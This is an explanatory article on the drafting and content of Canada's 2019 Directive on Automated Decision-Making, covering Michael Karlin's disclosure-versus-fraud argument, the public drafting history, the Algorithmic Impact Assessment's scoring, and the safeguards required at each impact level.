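# Michael Karlin and the open drafting of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making

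## Michael Karlin and the tradeoffs of automating government decisions

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets binding rules for federal departments that use software to make, or help make, decisions about people. Jane Philpott, then President of the Treasury Board, launched it on March 4, 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's news release, *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians* (2019), presented it as a guide to the "transparent and accountable use of AI". Michael Karlin advised on AI policy at the secretariat while officials there were drafting the rules, and in February 2018 he published a short article about the conflicts that any such rules would have to settle. The conflict he worked out furthest was over how much the government should tell people about how its software reaches decisions, when some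 of them may want to cheat the software.

### What the directive binds

The Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers that sets general administrative policy for the federal government. Its staff work in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (the secretariat), which writes administrative rules for departments, including the government's digital policies and standards (Borthwick, 2021, *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*). A directive is one of these rules and, according to a later secretariat slide deck, "sets mandatory requirements for how federal government organizations must operate." It is not a statute, so Parliament does not vote on it and the Treasury Board can amend it without a bill. It places no duties on provinces, cities or private companies, although a firm that sells software to a department may find its terms in the contract.

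The directive also doesn't cover the whole federal government. In effect, it applies to the departments on one schedule of the Financial Administration Act, such as Health, Transport and Natural Resources. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) warned that many other public bodies are not covered. The edition published by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2021) also exempts national security systems.

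Even inside those departments, the directive covers only administrative decisions, which are decisions by an official or department that affect someone's rights, interests or privileges, such as whether to grant a benefit or a permit. For these decisions, it applies to automated decision systems, which Fekete and Ip (2019), in *Government of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, described as technology that assists or replaces human judgement. Such a system need not use machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A program that rejects every applicant under 18 would qualify, but a forecast of forest fires would not, because it isn't used to make a decision about any particular person. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* leaves AI like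 the fire forecast to other rules, such as those on security and privacy.

Canadian law already imposes a duty of procedural fairness on officials who make administrative decisions. They must follow a fair process, which can include notice, reasons and a chance to respond, and courts expect more when a person has more to lose. Software can make this duty harder to meet. An officer who refuses a permit can explain why, however imperfectly, but a machine-learning system may reach the same result through millions of small calculations that are hard to put into words. The official who approves its recommendation may understand it no better than the applicant does.

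### Karlin's part in the drafting

The public record of Karlin's role is thin. A one-sentence biographical note in Policy Options, a Canadian public policy magazine, describes Karlin as an advisor at the secretariat who specialized in policy questions raised by AI and automation. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) cites a later post by Karlin and Noel Corriveau, "The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment: Take Two," published on Medium in 2018. The Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) is the questionnaire that a department completes to find its system's impact level, a grade from I to IV that determines which safeguards apply.

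Other people have a better documented claim to the directive itself. The Logic's *Bots in the bureaucracy* called Ashley Casovan, the secretariat's director of data architecture and innovation, "instrumental" in producing it. Casovan traced its origin to early 2018 and the immigration department's plans to automate part of its work. Corriveau, a Justice Department lawyer on assignment to the secretariat, was the only person to sign a proposal to bring the unfinished AIA to a machine-learning conference. The Government of Canada's *Event Agenda* for a federal symposium listed Marc Brouillard, the secretariat's chief technology officer, as the speaker on the new directive. Borthwick credited the AIA to the secretariat without naming any of its staff.

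Karlin held a relevant post at the time, argued in print for rules of this kind, and wrote publicly about the AIA. It is unknown which passages of the directive, if any, Karlin drafted, and the article can't be taken as a statement of what the secretariat had agreed.

### The case for AI and the case for care

The article, "Deploying AI responsibly in government," appeared in Policy Options in February 2018. Karlin, a public servant writing for other public servants, started from the fear that government was losing the public's confidence. Trust in institutions was falling worldwide. The Auditor General had repeatedly criticized federal services, and failed government IT projects looked worse beside what private companies were offering. Karlin argued that AI could help by answering people at any hour, fitting services to their needs, spotting threats to health and safety, and taking over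 tedious internal work. Some governments were already using it. Australia and Singapore had chatbots that helped people file taxes, the United States used chatbots to guide people through immigration and procurement rules, and Canada used AI to predict how infectious diseases would spread. Karlin said that a government that refused to adapt would risk becoming irrelevant, but did not promise that any of these uses would restore trust.

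Almost all of these examples are chatbots and forecasts, which don't decide anything about anyone's rights. They are good evidence that AI can be useful to a government, but not that it should assess benefit claims. Automating administrative decisions could also reduce trust in the government well before it increased it. In the conference proposal *The Government of Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, Corriveau cited a May 2018 Ipsos poll in which only 30% of Canadians found it acceptable for algorithms to decide who gets support such as employment insurance, and 28% found it acceptable for algorithms to carry out policies such as who can immigrate.

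Karlin saw reasons for care in algorithms that had already shaped decisions on parole, loans and hiring, because they relied on data whose collection or use may have been biased. Karlin pointed to a 2015 Carnegie Mellon study which found that Google's advertising system showed high-paying jobs to women less often than to men. A similar bias in public services could seriously harm vulnerable people. Karlin also doubted whether decisions by hard-to-interpret systems would survive review by a court or tribunal, and noted that the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, wanted limits on AI in public decisions affecting health, welfare or liberty. Karlin concluded that the government should take deliberate steps and learn from them, rather than rush to adopt the technology or wait for it to mature.

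Karlin wrote that this course means balancing "sometimes opposing forces," and the article names three pairs. It does not define them, but the rest of the argument shows roughly what each involves.

- **Innovation and stability.** A department that adopts new tools also runs services that people depend on every month. Karlin added a point specific to government: systems must be adaptable enough to serve successive governments equitably, so one cabinet's priorities cannot sit in the software beyond the reach of the next.
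- **Experimentation and inclusiveness.** The way to learn whether a tool works is to try it, but a trial on real applicants can go worst for those whom past data represent badly. Karlin's remedy was ethnic and gender diversity in the teams that build the systems. That may help a team notice a problem. It does not supply missing data.
- **Good service and program integrity.** Program integrity means paying only the people who are entitled to payment. Every check for fraud slows down somebody honest.

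Automation can improve both service and integrity when software quickly approves the simple claims and frees officers to look harder at the doubtful ones.

### How much to disclose

Karlin gave disclosure a single paragraph, and it is the most useful one in the article. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. People must have a clear way to challenge decisions that the government makes about them.
2. If they know too little about how an algorithm reached a decision, they cannot challenge it effectively.
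3. Information about how the algorithm works can also help someone who wants to defraud the government, because it shows how to get a false claim through.
4. The government has to prevent fraud as well as hear challenges. (Karlin takes this for granted.)
5. The government should therefore disclose enough to make a challenge possible, and stop before manipulation becomes easy.

Karlin did not say where that stopping point lies, but a hypothetical program can help to find it. Suppose the government repays people for repairs after a flood. Each year 10,000 honest people apply, and 9,000 of them claim $1,000 or less. The software pays those small claims in two days without checking receipts and sends the other 1,000 to officers, who take six weeks. Another 200 applicants are dishonest. They don't know about the $1,000 cutoff, so each asks for $1,500, and the officers catch them all. Then the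 department publishes the cutoff. The 200 now ask for $990 each, nobody checks their receipts, and the program loses $198,000 a year.

Suppose an honest applicant claims $1,400 and receives $900. To contest the decision, she needs to know that the officer rejected a $500 receipt because it had no date. Knowing about the $1,000 line wouldn't help her, because it determined who would review her claim, not how much the program owed her.

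Karlin's paragraph doesn't distinguish between rules about who qualifies and rules about which claims to check. Rules about who qualifies are often already public in legislation or regulations, and a person who has read them must still meet them or lie. A fraudster therefore wants the rules about which claims to check.

Keeping those rules secret causes problems too. If the software also sent every claim from one neighbourhood to an officer, residents would wait six weeks for money that others received in two days, and they could not learn why from letters about their individual payments. Applicants who compare notes will also soon work out that small claims move fast. The department could instead make the secret less valuable by checking a random tenth of the small claims. A dishonest applicant asking for $990 would then have a 90% chance of keeping the money and a 10% chance of a penalty.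 Any penalty above $8,910 would make the attempt lose money on average, even if everyone knew about the $1,000 line. But about 900 honest people would wait six weeks because of the checks, which is another form of Karlin's tension between service and integrity.

The severity of the conflict depends on what the government discloses. Giving an applicant the reasons for the decision in their case carries little risk. The reasons concern facts that the applicant mostly knows, and other people can learn little about the checks from them unless a group files many claims and pieces the rules together from the replies.

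Whether a published description of the system is harmful depends on its detail. "We check claims above $1,000" shows applicants how to avoid a check, while "we check some claims against receipts" does not. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat evidently believed that a useful description was possible. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Government of Canada* (2018), a white paper that officials drafted in public, makes the same disclosure argument in similar terms. It recommended telling applicants in advance that an algorithm would process their application, with a link to a plain-language page on the sources of data and recent performance audits. For the algorithms, logic and decision rules themselves, it asked only for more research, citing the danger of manipulation. The white paper names no author, and drafts were circulating before Karlin's article appeared, so it is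 impossible to tell whether Karlin brought the argument to the white paper or took it from there.

Karlin's worry applies most strongly to source code, because the code would contain the $1,000 line. Ordinary applicants are also least able to use code. The risk depends on what the program does. A fraudster would learn almost nothing new from code that applies a published tax rule, but may learn how to avoid being caught from code that detects fraud. Experts looking for errors or bias across thousands of cases have the most to gain from the code. For them, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggested a compromise that would let a skilled oversight body see code withheld from the public.

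The conflict Karlin describes is real but narrower than it sounds in the article. It is serious when a department discloses the rules that select claims for checking. Giving individuals the reasons they need raises much less of a conflict, so a department that cites fraud to justify withholding those reasons is stretching the argument. The 2019 directive has separate rules for notice, explanation and source code.

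The white paper also describes a tradeoff that Karlin's article does not. Letting people opt out of automated processing would give them more control over their personal information, but building a second route for them might be impractical and expensive. The secretariat left the question open, but it recommended letting people who receive a negative decision have an informed human revisit their application. This eases the disclosure problem somewhat for those who ask for a review, since a good reviewer may find an error that the applicant lacked the information to identify. It works only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the automated decision, and the secretariat doubted that officers would do so without specific instructions.

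### Courts, opposition parties and civil society

Others besides the applicant must be able to question a decision. In Policy Options, Karlin asked whether courts and tribunals would be ready for cases about algorithmic bias and human rights, and whether opposition backbenchers would have the tools to challenge a program that algorithms had partly designed and carried out. Karlin wrote that opposition parties and civil society need information that lets them question the government effectively. Much of the burden would fall on public servants, who would have to explain complex systems simply. Karlin expected them to become more data literate, and hoped that AI would break down the barrier between policy and technical staff, which "should never have existed."

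In the flood program, a member of Parliament would ask different questions from an applicant: how many claims the officers checked in each region, how many of those were false, and how long honest people waited. These totals would not reveal the $1,000 line, and they would expose the unfair treatment of one neighbourhood far better than any individual letter could. Karlin did not make this connection, but the article's concern for democratic institutions supports disclosing them, and its worry about fraud barely applies here.

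Someone also has to act on such figures, but in April 2018 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat conceded that no existing organization had both a clear mandate and the capability to respond to complaints about biased data or the design of an algorithm. As a partial substitute, Corriveau proposed that departments publish their AIA results in a standard form, so that researchers and civil society could compare which decisions the government was automating and how.

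## How the white paper and the directive were drafted in public

The secretariat wrote its rules on automated decisions in two overlapping stages. Officials first drafted a white paper to advise departments on AI, then a directive to bind them. They put versions of both online while they were still revising the wording. Readers can work out from those versions what officials changed and roughly when, but not who asked for the changes.

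### The white paper

The white paper, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Government of Canada*, opens with a history of its versions. Officials at the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat released six early versions between July 21 and October 16, 2017, and on October 27 they opened version 1.0 to public comment. By November 6 they had written a new introduction and a section on security, and on November 21 they added sections on inclusion and cybersecurity. They sent the December version to several companies and to the First Nations Information Governance Centre, which works on First Nations' control of their own data. In March 2018 they sent a version to the Privacy Commissioner, who oversees how federal institutions handle personal information. In April they sent version 2.0 to senior managers and translators.

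A timeline on the Government of Canada's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence (AI)* page gives October 2017 as the end of drafting for the white paper, six months before version 2.0. The timeline probably covers only the work leading up to the first version opened for comment. It also shows work on the directive starting that month, so officials were already writing binding rules when they invited comments on the white paper's advice.

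The overlap helps to explain the most consequential edit, the removal of a risk test that had been in an appendix to the white paper until November 21. Officials took it out because "it belongs more in directive format than in this white paper." A white paper can suggest that a department assess the risk of its software, but it can't require this or attach duties to the result. In version 2.0 the secretariat promised a separate tool to help departments judge how much automation suited a program, with guidance linked to the risk score. The AIA does this, although it is unclear how much of the old test officials reused.

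Version 2.0 also set out seven principles, which the secretariat intended to express in all future Treasury Board policy on AI:

1. People should always be governed by people, and should perceive that they are.
2. Government AI should reflect public service values and Canadian and international human rights obligations.
3. Departments answer for what their systems do, and should build systems that can stand an audit.
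4. Systems should be as transparent as privacy and national security allow.
5. Departments need a reliable fallback for when a system fails, and for people who can't use it.
6. The team that develops a system should be diverse, and should include people able to judge its ethical and social effects.
7. Departments should limit the harm to employees and, where feasible, create systems alongside the employees who will work with them.

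Officials quickly turned some of these principles into duties. Version 1.0 of the directive, from June 2018, has rules on notice, explanation and backup plans. It requires only training for employees and has no rule on the make-up of teams, which was also Karlin's remedy for exclusion. The first principle, government by people, had no firm rule to support it until later that year.

### From machine learning to automated decisions

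An early draft of the Treasury Board of Canada's rules was titled *Treasury Board Directive on the Use of Machine Learning for Decision-Making*, which suggests that it covered only machine learning. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, wrote on a personal website that the draft was on Google Docs and "now receiving comments from the community." Downes called it a "standard" and quoted its stated intention to let the government use machines for "insights and recommendations on administrative decisions" in compliance with "national and international ethical principles."

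The next dated evidence is a change log at the front of the Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive sur les processus décisionnels automatisés* (2018), the French text of version 1.0. According to the log, officials retitled the draft on May 4, 2018, and marked the date with a Star Wars joke. On June 6 they adopted "automated decision system" as the basic term. On June 25 they upgraded the document to a directive, although the title of the Google Doc already used that word.

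The new term widened the directive's scope, because the June draft does not limit it to machine learning. In the white paper, the secretariat had cited the Canada Revenue Agency's tax processing as an example of software that follows fixed rules. A directive on machine learning would not have covered such programs. But typing the wrong age limit into a benefit program can cause it to refuse thousands of people who qualify, and a refusal harms an applicant just as much whether the software learned the rule or a person typed it. The broader term also stops a department from avoiding the directive by choosing simpler software.

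The June draft differs from the draft Downes quoted in two other ways that matter nearly as much. The stated intention in the quoted draft concerned insights and recommendations, while the June draft also covers systems that make the whole decision. It expressly includes software that ranks cases by risk or picks cases for a human to investigate. The flood program's software would therefore fall under the directive because it uses a $1,000 threshold to send claims to an officer, even if an officer decided every large claim. The June draft also replaces ethical principles with principles of administrative law, such as legality and procedural fairness, which benefits applicants because a court can enforce procedural fairness.

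The June draft directive applies only to external services, so it does not cover software that a department uses on its own staff. It addresses none of the concerns that the secretariat raised about such software in the white paper. There, the secretariat compared constantly measuring employees' productivity to surveillance and said that AI should not make unsupervised decisions about human resources.

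Outsiders could comment on the drafts, but there is no sign that they could edit them. The white paper's history describes version 1.0 as a draft "for open comment," and Downes likewise mentioned only comments. Officials numbered the versions and kept the log. The government's wiki, GCwiki, linked to the latest version of the directive as a PDF, which visitors could read but not change. In testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca, Alex Benay, the government's chief information officer, said that officials had put their directives "on GitHub and Google Docs for the world to see." This fairly describes how the drafts were published, but it does not show that outsiders shared in their authorship.

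### The consultations of 2018

Officials also held meetings. The Government of Canada timeline lists these among others:

| Date in 2018 | Meeting | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| January 22 | Kick-off workshop | Over 100, from departments and agencies |
| February 13 | Design session for the directive | Officials from the secretariat and the immigration, innovation and employment departments |
| May 28 | AI Day | 120, from industry, academia and government |
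| June 12 | Justice AI task force | 25, including specialists in human rights, intellectual property and commercial law |
| September 18 | Consultation with the Office of the Privacy Commissioner | No number given |
| Autumn, no exact date | Sessions in Toronto and Montreal on the directive and the AIA | No number given; outsiders included the Université du Québec à Montréal, Osgoode Hall Law School, the research institute CIFAR and the AI Impact Alliance |

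The January workshop included the immigration department, the border agency and the revenue agency, all of which make very large numbers of decisions about people. They knew what software they had and what they wanted to buy, so it made sense to hear from them early. But the directive would bind them, so they also had an interest in keeping its requirements light.

The first meetings the timeline lists with outside bodies specifically about the rules are those with the Privacy Commissioner's office and in Toronto and Montreal, after version 1.0 had already gone for translation. AI Day included companies and academics, but the timeline doesn't break down the 120 participants or indicate how much of the day concerned the directive. People outside government who wanted to influence the spring drafts had to find the documents online and leave a comment.

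### What changed from draft to draft

Officials made two large changes in the May 4 draft, deleting an advisory board and adding a section on peer review in its place. The log doesn't include a reason for the switch. Weeks earlier, in the April white paper, the secretariat had suggested an "Automation Advisory Board" of internal and external experts, or a permanent body with its own staff, that could review any automated system and advise ministers before Cabinet approved a project. Under peer review, the department finds its own reviewer. At levels II and III of the June draft, one qualified expert is enough, and the expert may be a federal employee or a paid contractor. The department can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. A board would have seen many systems and could have compared them, but it would have needed money, staff and a mandate.

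Officials also added a duty to publish source code. In the white paper, the secretariat had only asked for more research on the question. Under the June draft, a department had to release all its code unless the system was classified as secret or a central board granted an exemption, and it had to publish its reasons for any exemption. By November, according to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Canada Treasury Board’s Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, by Jie Zhu, departments could also rely on the exceptions in the Access to Information Act. The later rule makes it easier to address the risk of fraud that Karlin had raised, but a department no longer has to persuade a central board before it withholds code.

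A smaller edit comes closest to having a traceable source. Until June 15, the draft required explanations at levels III and IV to cover "all the variables" in a decision. Officials cut this to "variables" because case law in each field would guide many of the decisions. The reason is a legal one, and the Justice task force, which gave direction on legal issues, had met three days earlier. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the task force prompted the edit. If it did, the edit came from a closed meeting of government representatives rather than a comment on a public draft.

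The log records the reasons for several other edits. Officials reworded the intellectual property clause to fit an existing government policy, rearranged the text to match the Treasury Board's template, and reduced the notice and backup planning requirements for low-impact projects. None of these edits is credited to a commenter, and neither are the white paper's new sections on inclusion and cybersecurity, which were added within a month of the call for comments. Readers may well have asked for those sections, but no change in either document can be traced to a particular public comment.

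The rule on who must approve a system changed after the log had ended. In the June draft, a level I system needs no approval. Level II and III systems need approval from the Enterprise Architecture Review Board, and a level IV system also needs specific authority from the Treasury Board. The Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, an undated draft guide on GitHub, has the same rule. In the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2019), Benay described the review board as a group of business and technology representatives from across government.

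By November the rule no longer included the board. In the version the Cyberjustice Laboratory described, the deputy head, the most senior public servant in a department, approved systems at levels II and III, and the Treasury Board approved those at level IV. The final directive kept deputy head approval for level III and Treasury Board approval for level IV.

This moved most of the approval power from a central committee to the department that wants the system. In its favor, a deputy head answers for the program and knows the law behind it, and in the white paper the secretariat had described accountability as running from ministers to deputy heads. A committee of technology officials might examine how a system connects to other systems and miss how it affects applicants. But a deputy head with a six-week backlog of flood claims has a strong reason to approve software meant to clear it,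 which the committee did not have.

Other changes between June and November strengthened the rules. The June draft did not require a human to take part in decisions at any level. By November, decisions at levels III and IV had to include specific points for human intervention, and a human had to make the final decision. This gave the white paper's first principle some force. Officials also broadened the idea of impact. In June, the levels depended on harm to a person, an entity or a government body. By November, they took into account effects on communities, health and ecosystems, how long those effects last and whether they can be reversed.

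The June draft gave departments three months to complete an AIA for every system already in use and required those systems to meet the other rules eventually. The directive as issued applies only to systems that departments developed or procured after April 2020, according to GCwiki's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. This change reduced departments' work, but the public did not get what would have been a first inventory of the software already making decisions about them.

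The Privacy Commissioner's office and the Toronto and Montreal groups met officials during these months, so they may have influenced any of these changes. The log, which is the only running explanation of the edits, stops on June 25.

### Corriveau's request for help with the AIA

Officials developed the AIA alongside the directive. Université Laval's *L'intelligence artificielle au sein du gouvernement canadien* places the step from white paper to impact assessment in March 2018, in its summary of a 2019 article by Fenwick McKelvey and M. MacDonald. Later that year Corriveau proposed a workshop on the assessment at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and was unusually frank in the proposal about what the secretariat had not yet worked out.

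Corriveau described an electronic survey that would replace long written assessments. Its questions would cover what a system does, what kind of decision results, whether the decision leaves room for discretion, and what recourse people have. Each answer would add or remove risk in five areas: effects on people, businesses and communities; effects on government operations; system complexity; data management; and procedural fairness. The total would give the impact level. The scores would be visible, so a department could see where its risk came from and reduce it.

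Corriveau asked conference participants to suggest questions that the survey had missed, propose better ways to score the answers, and run real or imagined cases through the tool to check whether it assigned the right levels. Scoring was "currently our greatest challenge." The secretariat had built two scoring systems and considered neither optimal.

Suppose each system is scored out of 10 in five areas. A system that decides refugee claims gets 10 for its effect on people and 2 in each of the other areas, because it is simple and well run. A badly managed system for fishing permits gets 4 in every area. The refugee system averages 3.6 and the permit system 4, so a tool that averaged the scores would put the stricter safeguards on fishing permits. Using only the highest score would fix the ranking, but then a department would gain nothing by improving its data or its audit trail. Whoever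 chooses the formula has to decide how far good management can offset a grave effect on someone's life. Machine-learning researchers can show how a formula scores test cases, but they have no special authority on that decision.

The secretariat also let people try the tool. An archived version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* has about 57 questions and takes 35 minutes. It gives a score in each of five areas and shows which answers raised it, and it doesn't store the answers. Anyone could invent a system, answer the questions and check whether the result seemed sensible. This was a better way to invite comments from technical readers than a page of draft rules, since they could demonstrate a bad score more easily than a badly worded clause. Benay told the committee that Mexico had already started using the tool.

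It is unclear what help came from Corriveau's proposal. According to Borthwick, McKelvey, who took part in consultations on the AIA, was still reporting in 2021 that critics thought the score left room for interpretation. Critics also doubted how much a questionnaire could evaluate.

### Who could take part

Open drafting let people outside government see the rules before they were final. Without the June draft, they would not know that officials had once planned to cover existing systems and to have a central board approve most of the riskier ones. Anyone who objects to either change can now cite the government's earlier wording.

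Most participants in the consultation were experts, according to the Université Laval summary, although McKelvey and MacDonald also cited the AIA as an example of reaching beyond the technology sector. The white paper was intended mainly for public servants, and secondarily for AI developers in universities and companies. The 2018 timeline lists no unions, no groups representing benefit claimants or immigrants, and nobody whom an automated system had refused. Yet the secretariat had urged departments, in the white paper, to involve unions early when automating work. It did meet with unions and the Canadian Human Rights Commission when it reviewed the directive in 2022.

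Claimants could have told officials what experts were less likely to know, such as whether people who apply by phone see a notice on a website, or whether someone without a lawyer can use an explanation that lists variables. Language was probably a barrier too, because officials sent both documents for formal translation only at the end of the main drafting. People who preferred to comment in French may have had to work from an English text.

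The government had promised a directive and an AIA in its plan for the Open Government Partnership, an international body to which governments make commitments on openness. In *Digital Government and Services*, the partnership's independent reviewer found it unclear how this part of the plan served any of the partnership's values, because that part mainly concerned spreading knowledge of AI among public servants. The reviewer gave no credit for the open drafting in Google Docs because the review covered only the written commitment.

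According to the same review, the secretariat collected public input on a separate digital policy in 2018 in two rounds and summarized each in a "What We Heard" report. This practice would have given the comments on the directive more weight, but there seems to be no such report for it. A person who commented on the advisory board in April could see in May that the board was gone, but had no way to learn whether anyone had read the comment.

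## What the directive of April 2019 requires

The directive was launched on March 4, 2019, and took effect on April 1. It applies only to automated decision systems that a department developed or procured after April 1, 2020, and departments had until that date to comply, so it bound no systems in its first year. A department that bought software in March 2020 could use it without completing an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA). Departments could easily find sellers, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had announced a list of pre-qualified AI suppliers at the launch. Officials had judged those firms partly on their ability to work responsibly and ethically, though a firm that met that standard could still sell a system that treated some applicants unfairly.

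Open Casebook's *Emerging Issues and Intersections* reproduces the original text for law students. That text differs in several places from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021). The 2019 rules on notice and explanation were weaker, and the changes to them matter most to applicants.

### What the directive covers

The directive covers software that makes or recommends an administrative decision. The decision must affect someone's rights, privileges or interests and come from an authorized official using a power under an Act of Parliament or the Crown's prerogative.

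The 2019 text leaves out:

- systems that serve only the government itself;
- national security systems;
- systems in a test environment;
- agents of Parliament, which are watchdogs such as the Auditor General, the Chief Electoral Officer and the Privacy Commissioner.

Agents of Parliament, agencies and Crown corporations (companies that the government owns) can adopt the rules by agreement with the secretariat.

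The exclusion for testing is unclear about pilots. The directive defines a test environment as the hardware, software and other tools needed to run a test, and doesn't mention whether the applicants are real. A pilot that decides 500 actual claims ought to count as production, because its decisions affect 500 people, but the definition doesn't prevent a department from calling it a test.

### Microsoft's objection

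On May 29, 2019, John Weigelt, Microsoft Canada's national technology officer, suggested to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that the government's wording might be too broad. He gave the example of a website that shows its French version to a visitor from Quebec. He said that the way "that documentation" was written, doing so seemed to require an "algorithmic risk assessment and notice to the public."

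Weigelt did not name the directive but was most likely referring to it. Nathaniel Erskine-Smith, a Liberal member, had just described the government's new AIA requirement and asked whether big-data companies should face the same one, and notice is another of the directive's duties. Some doubt remains because Weigelt had earlier mentioned an AI ethics framework that another Canadian body, the CIO Strategy Council, was working on.

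The objection is mostly wrong as a criticism of the directive. The definition of an automated decision system is broad and, taken alone, might cover a script that chooses a website's language. But the directive applies only where there is an administrative decision, and no official exercises a legal power when a website opens in French. The visitor also loses nothing if they can switch to English with one click.

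A site with no English version would be more serious, since Canadians have legal rights to federal services in both official languages, but language law already covers that. Even if the directive did cover a localization script, the script would almost certainly rate level I, which requires no notice. The department would have to complete and publish an AIA, so that part of Weigelt's complaint would still be valid.

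The objection is stronger against Erskine-Smith's proposal. Companies don't make administrative decisions, so a law extending these rules to them would need another test for which software it covers. If lawmakers copied only the definition of an automated decision system, the law could easily cover website localization. Weigelt nevertheless agreed with the idea in principle and applauded the government for acting.

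### How the AIA sets the impact level

The directive requires a department to complete an AIA before a system goes into production and to apply the safeguards for the resulting impact level. The secretariat maintains the questionnaire and its scoring formula separately, and can change the formula without amending the directive.

A later version of the questionnaire, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation, meaning what the department is doing to manage the risk. It works as follows:

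1. Answers about risk add up to a raw score of at most 126 points. Data accounts for up to 44 of them, the impact of the decision for 42, the project for 27, the type of decision for 7 and the algorithm for 6.
2. Answers about mitigation add up to a separate score of at most 46.
3. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, which takes 37, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise it deducts nothing.
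4. The tool converts the result to a percentage of the maximum. Up to 25% is level I, 26% to 50% is level II, 51% to 75% is level III, and anything higher is level IV.

Suppose a department plans to use software that recommends whether to grant a benefit to people who care for a sick relative. The system has a raw score of 70, or 56%, which puts it at level III. If the department earns 37 mitigation points, the score falls to 59.5, or 47%, and the system drops to level II, which doesn't require a human to make the final decision. With 36 points, it stays at level III, which does.

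The directive describes the levels by the likely impact on the rights, health or well-being, and economic interests of individuals and communities, and on the sustainability of an ecosystem.

| Level | Likely impact | Typical effects |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual |

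Decisions at each level only "often" have the effects in the right-hand column, so reversibility and duration are not strict conditions. A wrongful refusal that leaves someone without rent money for a month is short-term, but its impact may still be high.

The score can put a system at a different level than these descriptions would. A system with the maximum points for both impact and type of decision, and none elsewhere, would score 49 of 126, or 39%. That would put it at level II, however irreversible its decisions were. A real system of that kind would probably score higher, for example because its clients are vulnerable or its data are sensitive. Still, adding up points does not solve the scoring problem that Corriveau raised in 2018.

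Officials who don't know the answer to a question are told to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, because the department gets no credit for a measure it can't confirm. But it also means that a department that knows little about its own system's risks will make the system look safer than it is.

### The safeguards at each level

These are the requirements that vary by level in the 2019 text:

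| Safeguard | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before the decision | None | Plain-language notice on the program's website | Plain-language documentation of the system on relevant websites | Same as level III |
| Explanation after the decision | General explanation of common results, such as a list of frequently asked questions | Explanation of a denial, on request | Explanation with every denial | Same as level III |
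| Human involvement | None required | None required | Specific points for human intervention; a human makes the final decision | Same as level III |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert, or an alternative such as publication in a journal | Same as level II | At least two experts, or publication in a journal |
| Employee training | None | Documentation on the system | Documentation and completed courses | Documentation, recurring courses and a way to verify completion |
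| Backup plan | None | None | Required | Required |
| Approval | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

At levels III and IV, the website documentation must describe how the system's components work, how the system supports the decision, the results of any reviews or audits, and the data the department used to train it. This may be the most useful thing the directive provides for journalists and researchers, though it is background for applicants.

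The 2019 directive required notice only on websites, so someone who applied by phone or on paper could go through the whole process without learning that software was involved. In its 2021 edition, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat required notice through every channel a program uses, including mail, telephone and service in person. It also removed the words "upon request" at level II, so every denial from level II upward had to come with an explanation.

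An explanation has to be "meaningful" and cover how and why the department made the decision, but the 2019 text doesn't define "meaningful". It also doesn't make clear what counts as a denial. In the flood program described earlier, an applicant claimed $1,400 and received $900. The sensible reading is that the department denied the other $500 and has to explain why. These duties apply on top of any other legal requirement to give reasons, so a low impact level doesn't excuse a department from procedural fairness.

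Peer review under the directive requires a department to consult an expert, but not to follow the advice. At level II, the department also doesn't have to tell the public what the expert found. At levels II and III, the expert can come from any level of government, a university or a non-governmental organization, or can be a contractor. At level IV, experts from government must work at the National Research Council, Statistics Canada or the Communications Security Establishment, the country's electronic intelligence agency. Another option is an advisory board chosen by the secretariat, the only remnant of the board that officials deleted from the draft in May 2018.

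### Duties at every level

Even for a level I system, the department must publish the final AIA results on a government website, update the AIA when the system's functions or scope change, assess security risks during development, and consult its lawyers. In 2021 the secretariat specified that the legal advice should begin at the concept stage, when the department can still change the design easily.

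Before launch, the department must set up a process to test the system's data for unintended bias and other factors that could make the results unfair. The 2019 table refers specifically to training data, which suits machine learning better than software with fixed rules. If a programmer types the wrong age limit into a benefit program, there is no training data to test. The reference to other factors might cover the mistake, and so might the separate duty to monitor results.

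The department must monitor the system for as long as it runs, looking for unintended outcomes and checking that it complies with the law and the directive. In 2019 the department also had to test the data routinely to check that they were still relevant, accurate and up to date. The secretariat dropped that line from the table in 2021, although departments still had to validate their data. The secretariat also added a duty to document systems' decisions, without which monitoring would be difficult.

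The directive's single sentence on recourse requires departments to provide clients with "any applicable recourse options that are available to them." Applicants can use a program's existing appeal process, but the directive doesn't create one where none exists. The white paper recommended that an informed human revisit negative decisions, but the directive does not include this as a general right.

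Departments must also publish information on how effectively and efficiently each system meets the program's objectives. A department could satisfy this requirement by publishing an average processing time, without reporting who received wrong decisions.

The rules on software depend on who owns it. When a department uses proprietary software, it must receive and safeguard every released version. The government must keep the right to access and test the system for an audit, investigation or court case, and to let outside experts examine it, with safeguards against unauthorized disclosure.

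Custom source code that the government owns has to be released to the public, with three exceptions:

- the code processes data classified as Secret, Top Secret or Protected C, the highest grade for sensitive information outside national security;
- the Access to Information Act would exempt or exclude it from disclosure;
- the Chief Information Officer of Canada grants an exemption.

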